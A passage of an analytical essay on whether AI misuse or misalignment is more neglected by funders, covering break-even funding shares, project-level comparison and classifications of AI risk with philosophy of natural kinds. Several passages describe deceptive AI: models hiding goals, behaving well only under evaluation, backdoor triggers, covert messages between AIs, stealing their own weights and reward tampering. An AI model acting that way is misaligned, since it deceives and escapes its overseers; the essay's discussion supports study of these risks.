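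Experts would probably not move that far. In the replication's job question, the equal split fell from 50% to 10%, but the average answer fell by only 12 points, about three-tenths as much. If experts moved by the same proportion, misalignment would fall from 50% to about 40%, and misuse would go from the same scale as misalignment to about 1.5 times as large. With the 2026 figures, this would raise the break-even share from 0.55% to about 0.9%. An analyst who counted 0.7% of security spending would then favour misalignment after the first survey and misuse after the second, even though the experts knew the same things in both.

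Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. A survey that lists five kinds of misuse should therefore also divide misalignment into kinds, such as systems that hide their goals and systems that resist correction. There is no correct number of items, but running the survey with several lists would show how much the answers change.

### Checking someone else's ranking

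Most people will meet a finished claim that one of the risks is more neglected, without the calculation behind it. Five checks catch most of the mistakes:

- Do scale and resources cover the same harm? A claim that misuse already gets $385 billion belongs beside an estimate of all the harm from crime and disease, not of AI-enabled attacks alone.
- Where did the shared work go? The OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic account for $350 million of the broad misalignment total, and both fund some work on misuse. Moving all of their money to the misuse side raises the narrow-to-broad ratio from 0.27 to 0.57. The right adjustment is smaller, because the foundation also funds model safety.
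- Does the comparison use the same unit on both sides? Chaver's estimate of 40 to 60 FTEs in AI infrastructure security is about a quarter of the 194 FTEs in the narrow alignment count from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. In dollars, narrow misuse gets 2.3 times as much as narrow misalignment. The ranking therefore reverses with the unit, partly because the headcount omits everyone who makes commercial products for securing AI applications.
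- What year are the figures from? *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. The broad total for 2026 is at least 37 times as large, so a ranking from 2020 says little about the next dollar now.
- What is the break-even share, and how close is it to the share the analyst counted? If the break-even share is 0.55% and the analyst counted 10%, that estimate could be 18 times too high without changing the ranking. If the analyst counted 0.6%, almost any error could reverse it.

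A ranking that fails one of these checks may still be correct. For example, if the misuse total includes too much money but misuse still ranks as more neglected, correcting the total only widens the gap. It is worth checking which way an error shifts the result before rejecting the conclusion.

### Comparing projects instead

If the ranking reverses under reasonable boundaries, a funder can compare the available projects instead of the categories. Michael Dickens, an effective altruist who has written about choosing where to donate, thinks people should usually do this anyway, because they pay for something specific, such as deworming tablets or a campaign for an immigration bill, rather than for "global poverty" as a whole.

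Dickens considers scale, tractability and neglectedness useful for deciding which problems deserve a closer look, but not for making the final choice, because the framework describes problems and a donor has to choose between solutions. Dickens also objects to scoring a cause on each factor and adding up the scores, since the factors matter only through their effect on what the next dollar achieves.

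Dickens proposes asking how much good a particular project has done so far, how strong the evidence for that is, and how the next dollar might differ from past ones. Dickens used a looser version of this method to assess Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising organisation, before donating to it.

This has a clear advantage for projects that reduce both misuse and misalignment. Suppose a funder has three options, with invented costs and benefits:

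| Project | Cost | Misuse harm prevented | Misalignment harm prevented | Total per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | $1m | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Detecting hidden goals in models | $1m | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Protecting model weights | $2m | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Per $1 million, protecting model weights prevents 1.5 units of misuse, which is less than DNA screening prevents, and 1 unit of misalignment, which is less than detecting hidden goals prevents. A funder who picked a category first and then the best project in it would never choose to protect model weights, even though it is the best of the three projects when both benefits are counted. Comparing the projects directly avoids this mistake and doesn't require assigning them to categories.

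This method has a drawback, because someone has to estimate the numbers. A team that closes fraudsters' accounts can record how many it caught and roughly how much money they took. A team that tries to prevent an engineered pandemic, or stop an AI system from taking control, may work for decades without visible success or failure. Dickens's method relies on past results, so it could favour projects against everyday misuse simply because their results are easier to see. The funder would then need to rely more on intermediate results, such as whether a test detects hidden goals that researchers trained into a model.

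Trevor Levin goes further than Dickens and would mostly drop neglectedness as a separate factor. In a discussion with other effective altruists, Levin called the concept a disaster for the movement, but admitted this was hyperbole. Levin complains that people dismiss an idea as "not neglected" instead of looking at the existing projects and asking whether they could do better.

According to Levin, much of the money in a crowded field may pay for ineffective work, and it is hard to know how to count that money. Like Halstead, Levin thinks it is often easier to judge directly what more resources would achieve than to estimate tractability and neglectedness separately. The fact that other people work in a field is also weak evidence that they can make progress there.

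Levin's best example is science, where Open Philanthropy found good projects to fund even though the field looks crowded, with more than $2 trillion spent on research worldwide. These projects included Nobel Prize-winning work on designing proteins by computer. Levin also thinks effective altruists have outdone established organisations in American political polling and in testing campaign messages.

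Several people defended neglectedness. One replied that "scientific research" is far too broad a category, and that judging by categories this broad would rule out work on the welfare of farmed shrimp because animal shelters already receive a lot of money. Another pointed out that every neglected field is part of some larger field that isn't neglected. The protein work may therefore show that Open Philanthropy found a neglected area within science. In that case, neglectedness was a good guide once someone had drawn the boundary in the right place. Levin agreed that science was too broad, but thought the same of other fields that people call crowded, such as American politics.

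This reply is largely right, but it also shows that a funder can learn little from the label on a large category. One participant considered information security in the US government not very neglected, but thought security standards for data centres that train the most advanced models were neglected.

The other defence concerns what would happen anyway. Suppose many research groups were already planning polls on AI safety and many funders wanted to pay for them. A new donor could be right that the polls were important and easy to carry out, and still achieve almost nothing, because the polls would happen without the donation. Levin agreed that it matters whether someone else would solve the problem.

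They also disagreed about when neglectedness is most useful. One participant thought it mattered mainly for broad fields, where nobody can examine every opportunity. For a specific purchase, such as malaria nets, a donor can check whether others are already providing them. Levin thought the reverse might be true, because a crowded field can still contain good opportunities, while it is very relevant whether someone has already tried a specific solution. Both would have the funder find out what others are doing about the specific project, so their positions are fairly close.

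Levin conceded that neglectedness might help someone scan thousands of possible causes, and one of the defenders was content to keep it for that. It is a reasonable first filter when nobody has time to look at every project. But a funder choosing between misuse and misalignment has only two categories, and each contains both crowded and nearly empty areas. They would probably learn more by asking a few people in each field which good projects lack money and who else might fund them.

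## Whether any division of AI risks is principled

Misuse and misalignment may each contain crowded and nearly empty areas because people drew the line between them in the wrong place, or because no line would do much better. A principled division of AI risks has to be impartial, meaning that the reason for the line doesn't depend on the ranking it produces. An analyst who leaves fraud investigators out of misuse, for example, needs a reason that would convince someone who hopes misuse will look crowded. The division also has to be uniform, meaning that the risks in each category are alike in the ways that matter for its purpose. Sorting charities by the first letter of their names is impartial but not uniform, because the charities that begin with M have nothing in common that would help a donor.

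Whether the risks in a category are alike in the ways that matter depends on the purpose of the division. A judge needs to know whom to hold responsible, an engineer what to build, and a funder where the next dollar will do the most good. The same division might suit all three, but that isn't guaranteed.

### Dividing by cause

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 published documents. Where a document gave enough detail, they classified the risk by responsibility, intent and timing, as Mylius's tool does for incidents. The documents attributed 42% of these risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. They classified about a fifth as "other".

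That fifth, the "Other" category, includes both risks that come from people and AI systems interacting and risks whose source the document left unclear, so it isn't the share of AI risks with mixed causes. The true share could be lower because some documents were vague, or higher because, as Slattery and colleagues point out, existing frameworks rarely include theory about interactions. The percentages describe what people have written about, and the repository doesn't record how likely or severe any risk is, so they can't be used to estimate scale.

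Slattery and colleagues also sort the risks by kind of harm, but this classification doesn't fully separate misuse from misalignment. "Malicious actors and misuse" is one of seven domains, and AI that pursues its own goals belongs to another, on the safety and failures of AI systems. That domain also includes AI with dangerous capabilities, which could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or a simple failure. A grant to find out whether models can design viruses would fall in this domain, and a funder couldn't tell from the classification whether the grant addressed misuse or misalignment.

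Grey and Segerie divide risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, because they want to know where to intervene. They don't claim to have found the best division, and they note that misuse can enable misalignment by corrupting a model's training. Suppose a saboteur slips bad examples into the training data and the model later acts against its developer. The saboteur bears primary responsibility, but catching them won't repair the model. The developer still needs a way to find and remove the bad behaviour, which is alignment work.

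Dividing risks by cause does well on impartiality, since one can ask who wanted a harm without looking at anyone's budget. The resulting categories are also reasonably uniform for a court, but much less so for a funder. The repository's misuse domain contains both biological weapons development and student plagiarism, and hardly any measure against one would help with the other.

### Dividing by remedy

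A funder pays for remedies, so it may make more sense to group harms by what would prevent them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, do this for Google DeepMind. They ask abstract questions, such as which actor has bad intent, instead of sorting by subject, such as cyberattacks. They get four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user is the adversary. The remedy is to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors, for example by vetting users and protecting a model's weights.
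- **Misalignment:** the AI is the adversary. The remedy is to train it better, and to limit the damage it can do if training fails.
- **Mistakes:** nobody is the adversary. An AI that runs a power grid might burn out a line because it didn't know the line needed repair. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, should help a lot.
- **Structural risks:** many people, organisations or AI systems interact badly, and changing any one of them wouldn't have prevented the harm. Each of these risks may need its own solution, often a new norm or institution.

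Misuse and misalignment do differ in how a developer gathers evidence about them. To check its defences against misuse, a developer can ask its own staff to try to misuse the model. Testing this way for misalignment is harder, because a deceptive model may behave well whenever it is being evaluated. But Shah and colleagues think a developer can assess misalignment for a given input by examining the model alone, whereas misuse also depends on who is using the model and what for.

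The remedies still overlap. Monitoring and access control appear on the lists for both misuse and misalignment, because Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat a possibly misaligned AI as an untrusted insider. They say their areas are not a categorisation, since the areas overlap and don't cover everything. In their example, a misaligned AI recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights. They would respond with remedies from both areas, which is sensible engineering but doesn't settle which area the spending should be counted under.

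Misalignment is also a varied category. Under their definition, it includes software that rejects too many loan applications from minorities, a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user thinks, and a system that hides a long-term plan from its developer. Shah and colleagues expect problems like the hidden plan to be harder to fix than the other two.

Some remedies may even conflict. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates harms caused by competent AI from harms caused by incompetent AI. People who want AI to act judiciously in society often worry that it isn't capable enough, and may want to improve it. People who want to avoid an AI takeover worry about systems that are too capable, so they could object to that improvement. A single budget for alignment is hard to interpret if two people can both be working on alignment while each thinks the other is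 making things worse.

The definitions also leave a gap. Shah and colleagues count a harm as misuse or misalignment only if it goes against the developer's intent. If the head of an AI company orders its own system to help seize power, the resulting harm is neither. It also isn't a mistake, and it isn't structural if stopping that one person would have prevented it. The gap is understandable in a plan for what a developer can do about its technology. But a funder worried about developers would find no category that covers this danger, and could overlook it when adding up either misuse or misalignment.

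### Dropping the distinction

Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, asks whether people should stop distinguishing misuse from misalignment. The talk draws on Ngo's research at OpenAI but is described as a provocation. People now use AI as a tool, but as AI systems become agents, misusing one will increasingly mean telling it to do something by itself. The events may then look the same whether a person gave the order or the AI decided alone.

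Ngo thinks the technical work is similar as well, and gives several parallels:

- A developer needs much of the same equipment to monitor users for misuse and to monitor an AI for misalignment.
- A deceptively aligned model behaves well until some point at which it switches to a different plan. A model with a backdoor behaves well until it sees an input that an attacker secretly trained it to react to. In both cases, the developer is looking for inputs that radically change the model's behaviour.
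- One AI might hide a message to another in ordinary text. A user might write a prompt that gets around a model's rules. Either way, the developer wants to know whether some input can make the model do something bad.

The other half of the argument is that two cases of misuse may need opposite policies. People usually treat bioweapons as a problem of terrorists using open models, which anyone can download. Ngo replies that militaries have probably built most of the worst bioweapons. A state with a weapons programme will have advanced AI whether or not anyone releases an open model, so releasing one might mainly help defenders. The best policy against states could therefore be the opposite of the one that would stop terrorists. Misalignment varies in the same way. A misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one deployed by a company to a million people, or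 one in use throughout a major military.

Ngo suggests replacing the distinction between misuse and misalignment with the concept of "misaligned coalitions", meaning groups of people and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. A terrorist group or a corporation that breaks the law could be one. Ngo argues that we usually don't need to know whether the people or the AIs are in charge.

That is true of some measures. Denying a group money, computers or a laboratory weakens it whoever leads it. Even an AI leading a coalition may need human helpers, who can fear prison. But other measures depend on the leader. Shah and colleagues describe how societies prevent deliberate harm partly by making it impossible and partly by making it unattractive, for example through the threat of prison. That threat may deter a human leader but gives no leverage over an AI. Other measures work only on an AI,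 because a developer can retrain a model or study its internal activity but can't do this with a terrorist.

Some measures would have opposite effects depending on who leads the coalition. A more obedient AI would strengthen a coalition led by a person, but would never have started one itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this trade-off, which seems to be the best reason to keep the distinction between misuse and misalignment.

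Ngo's proposal also leaves out many cases, such as a fraudster who only wants money or a chatbot that flatters its users, because neither is trying to grab power. The table below applies four schemes to the same cases.

| Case | Slattery and colleagues, by kind of harm | Grey and Segerie | Shah and colleagues | Ngo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal sends scam emails written by AI | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse | Not covered |
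| An AI hides its goals and tries to take control | AI system safety | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misaligned coalition |
| A misaligned AI recruits a criminal to steal its weights | Both of the above | A combination | Both misuse and misalignment | Misaligned coalition |
| The head of an AI company uses its system to seize power | Socioeconomic harm | Systemic risk | Not covered | Misaligned coalition |
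| An AI burns out a power line by mistake | AI system safety | An accident, which makes other risks worse | Mistake | Not covered |

Only Ngo groups the power-seeking executive with the power-seeking AI. This could help someone who cares mainly about seizures of power, since the two cases may call for some of the same checks. The bioweapons argument suggests also dividing risks by the size of the actor. Measures against small groups tend to centralise control of AI, while measures against governments and large companies tend to spread it out. For a policymaker deciding whether to restrict open models, dividing risks by size probably produces more uniform groups than dividing them into misuse and misalignment.

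### Grouping work of equal marginal value

A funder could ignore causes and remedies and define a category as work in which the next dollar does about the same good wherever it goes. Averages within such a category can't mislead anyone, because merging parts with equal marginal values is harmless.

The values don't have to be exactly equal. A category's spread is the value of the next dollar in its best part divided by the value of the next dollar in its worst part. If misuse has a spread of t, the next dollar in its best part is worth at most t times the misuse average, because the worst part can't be worth more than the average. So if the average for misalignment is more than t times the average for misuse, some work on misalignment must beat everything in misuse.

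One category's lead over another is therefore safe to act on if it is larger than the spread within the category that is behind. In the invented example that merged AI-specific safeguards with general security, misalignment led by a factor of about 570, but the spread within misuse was 150/0.025, or 6,000, and the best opportunity was in misuse. If the spread had been only 10, a lead of 570 would have been more than enough to act on.

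Grouping AI risks by equal marginal value makes each category as uniform as a funder could want, but it does badly on impartiality because the definition of the categories already determines their ranking. If an analyst puts all the most valuable work in one category, that category will rank first. It is better to draw the line for some other reason, such as shared remedies, and then check how much marginal value varies within each category.

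These categories would also change as funding changed. Suppose two projects each get $1 million a year and have the same marginal value. With logarithmic returns, giving one of them another $1 million a year halves the value of its next dollar. The projects would no longer belong in the same category, even though the harms and the research were the same as before.

### What philosophers say about natural divisions

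In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates says that a good classification divides things at their natural joints, as a good butcher does. Philosophers call the resulting groups natural kinds. If misuse and misalignment were natural kinds, a funder who ignored the difference would be missing something about the world, whatever the funder's aims.

Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, thinks the comparison with butchery is unfortunate because a butcher has only one project. A pig consists of molecules, cells and metabolic systems, and different sciences need to divide it differently. Magnus therefore defines a natural kind relative to a domain of enquiry. The category must help people predict and explain what happens in that domain better than other categories would. Mosquito species are natural kinds for the study of epidemics because they are central to explaining how malaria spreads.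 Tuna species are not, even though tuna of one species also resemble each other.

By this definition, there is a good case that the line between human and AI adversaries is natural for some enquiries. Predicting how an adversary will respond to the threat of prison, for example, requires knowing whether it is a human or an AI. The case is weaker for the study of monitoring tools. If Ngo is right about how much of the equipment is the same for both, an engineer could do just as well by dividing threats into sudden and gradual changes of behaviour.

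Richard Boyd proposed a different account, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying process. No single property is essential. Members of a species, for example, share many traits because they inherit them and live in similar conditions, though any one animal may lack some of them.

Deceptive AI fits this quite well. Shah and colleagues expect training to reward several habits at once, including acquiring resources, seeking influence and hiding bad behaviour, because all of them help a system score well. They also describe an experiment in which some models that had learned small tricks, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to tamper with the code that set their rewards. This is some evidence that flattery and more serious cheating have a common source, but the tampering was only occasional, so the connection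 may not be strong.

Misuse looks less like a cluster. A fraudster, a terrorist and a dictator all intend harm, but it is hard to think of a process that would give them much else in common. They all have access to capable AI, but so do the people who use it properly. It might therefore be better to treat misuse as several kinds of risk than as one.

This doesn't prove that misuse is an artificial category, because a category could fail Boyd's test and still be useful in research. In *Scientific kinds*, Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014) report that Boyd's theory is becoming the received view among philosophers of science, but object that it neglects many kinds.

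John Dupré goes furthest in accepting different classifications. Under his promiscuous realism, a cook who separates broccoli from Brussels sprouts and a biologist who puts both in one species are both tracking real differences. In *Promiscuous Realism* (1996), Dupré argues that evolution is too diverse a process to produce one privileged set of categories for every enquiry. He was replying to a paper of the same title in which Wilson defends an alternative where biologists combine their definitions of species into one. Dupré admits that future science might converge in this way but thinks it unlikely.

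Perhaps each branch of biology could settle on a single classification, with one for birds and another for microbes. Dupré replies that ecologists study how very different organisms interact, so they have to use all of these classifications together. A funder comparing misuse with misalignment is in much the same position. Police sort crimes by offence, virologists sort threats by pathogen, and alignment researchers sort failures by how training goes wrong. Each scheme may suit its own field, but the funder has to compare work across fields.

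AI risks also differ from species in that people build the institutions that respond to these risks, and the response to misuse has no obvious boundary. Kaiser and Krickel, in *Individuation of Cross-Cutting Causal Systems in Cognitive Science and Behavioral Ecology*, discuss how scientists study systems that have no natural boundary. Some biologists argue, for example, that a spider's web is part of the system by which it pays attention. The spider tightens the threads in promising areas so that vibrations from there reach it more strongly. If they are right, the system extends beyond the spider's body.

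Kaiser and Krickel recommend first deciding what the system is responsible for, such as attention, and then looking for the parts relevant to it. Not every cause is a part. An animal needs a beating heart to remember anything, but the heart is only a background condition for memory. One test is whether a specific change in the part causes a specific change in what the system does, and whether a specific change in what the system does causes a specific change in the part. The heart fails this test because stopping it just switches memory off, which isn't a specific enough change.

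Someone counting work on AI misuse can do something similar. Suppose the aim is to prevent deaths from viruses designed with AI. More sewage monitoring would help officials notice an outbreak sooner, and a greater threat would lead them to do more monitoring, so monitoring belongs in the count. A laboratory also needs electricity, but more electricity wouldn't help it find more viruses, so electricity is a background condition, though it may still belong in the laboratory's budget. The same part can belong to two systems, as when eye movements help with both seeing and remembering. This fits the practice of counting shared work in full under both risks.

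The method is limited because nobody can run an experiment that raises the number of engineered pandemics to see which budgets change. It also doesn't determine whether the analyst should start with everyday fraud or with pandemics.

### Real, arbitrary or relative to a decision

There is a good case that the line between misuse and misalignment is real. Whether an adversary is a person or an AI affects how well deterrence and retraining work, and whether an AI's obedience helps or hurts. These differences don't depend on anyone's budget or preferences, but they don't show that this line matters more than others. The distinctions between small and large actors, and between a scam and a pandemic, are just as real.

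If the line between AI misuse and misalignment were arbitrary, any other division would work as well, but some would be worse. Sorting AI risks alphabetically, for example, would be useless to judges, engineers and funders. Four schemes treat the power-seeking executive in four different ways, which could be taken as evidence that the line is arbitrary, but we would expect the schemes to disagree if they were written for different purposes.

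Whether a division is sound probably depends on the decision it is used for. A court deciding who should pay damages can divide harms by cause. A developer planning its defences can use the areas that Shah and colleagues propose, and a legislature deciding whether to restrict open models may do better with Ngo's division by size. A funder needs categories in which the value of the next dollar varies little among the projects it could support. A foundation that can pay only for university research, for example, needn't consider the value of the next dollar spent on police.

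### Can funders draw whatever line suits them?

If the right way to divide AI risks depends on the decision, a funder who has always wanted to support alignment could describe the decision in a way that favors alignment. Philosophers have raised a similar objection to Dupré, complaining that accepting so many classifications as legitimate amounts to relativism. One argued that Dupré would have to put creationism on the same footing as evolutionary biology.

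Magnus answers that choosing a purpose doesn't let anyone choose the facts. Creationist categories fail in biology because they don't help biologists predict or explain anything. Another example is the food writer Alton Brown, who made terrible cheesecakes until he decided that a cheesecake is a custard pie and not a cake. Brown could choose to care about baking, but he couldn't choose which category would make the cheesecake turn out well.

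A funder's choice of line between misuse and misalignment has to pass the same kind of test. If the line is meant to group work of similar value, others can check whether it does. If a different line would serve the decision equally well but reverse the ranking, the funder has no grounds for reporting only one of the two rankings. As with sorting the harms, it helps to write down the decision the line is meant to inform before looking at any budgets.

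A determined funder can still pick a convenient decision, but the conclusion then applies only to that decision. "Alignment is the better choice for a foundation that pays only for university research" may be true and useful to a few people. It doesn't support the claim that misalignment is more neglected than misuse, which is what most people will want to know about.

The objection is harder to answer because funders also shape the fields they classify. If they pay for organisations that describe their work as alignment, the staff will read the same papers, attend the same events and apply for the same grants. Alignment will then look like a natural category partly because funders treated it as one. Magnus calls categories that people devise together with the things they describe "fungible kinds". For example, a chef who invents a new dish can make almost any classification of it work by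 adjusting the recipe. Magnus doesn't count fungible kinds as natural, because many other classifications would have worked too. The success of a funding category is similarly weak evidence about the underlying harms.

Such a category can still matter. Magnus discusses meerkats, which have different alarm calls for different threats. A biologist needs to know how meerkats group threats to explain their behavior, even if the threats in each group have nothing else in common. Likewise, a donor who learns other donors' categories can better predict where their money will go. That would help in estimating R, but it wouldn't show how much good the next dollar would do.

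### Does the test assume the answer?

The spread of a category depends on the marginal values of its parts, but people use categories because those values are hard to estimate. An analyst who already knew the values would not need categories, and one who doesn't know them seems to have no way to check the spread.

This would be a decisive objection if comparing two parts of a category were as hard as comparing two categories. Often it is easier, because some of the hardest unknowns cancel. Suppose protective equipment could prevent 30% of the harm from an engineered pandemic and gets $300 million a year, while DNA screening could prevent 10% of it and gets $100 million (all invented figures). Let p be the probability of such a pandemic and H the harm it would do. If both have the same tractability k, the marginal values per $1 million are

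k × 0.3pH/300 and k × 0.1pH/100.

Both equal 0.001kpH, so the two belong together whatever k, p and H are. To compare either with work on misalignment, the analyst would need p, H, and the probability and harm of losing control of an AI system, and experts disagree most about those numbers.

A rough answer is often enough, too. An analyst can start with a broad category, split off any part that is obviously better or worse than the rest, and estimate again. Most people could tell that an extra dollar for protecting model weights does more against AI catastrophes than an extra dollar for ordinary office firewalls, without quantifying either. The analyst can stop when the gap between the categories is clearly larger than the spread within the lower-ranked one, or when further splitting wouldn't change where the money goes.

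The probabilities cancel only when the parts of a category address the same danger. This is true of engineered pandemics but not of misuse as a whole, because the probability of a pandemic doesn't cancel against the probability of a scam. An analyst can therefore check a category such as engineered pandemics with fairly little effort. Checking misuse means comparing pandemics with fraud and seizures of power, which is nearly as hard as comparing misuse with misalignment.
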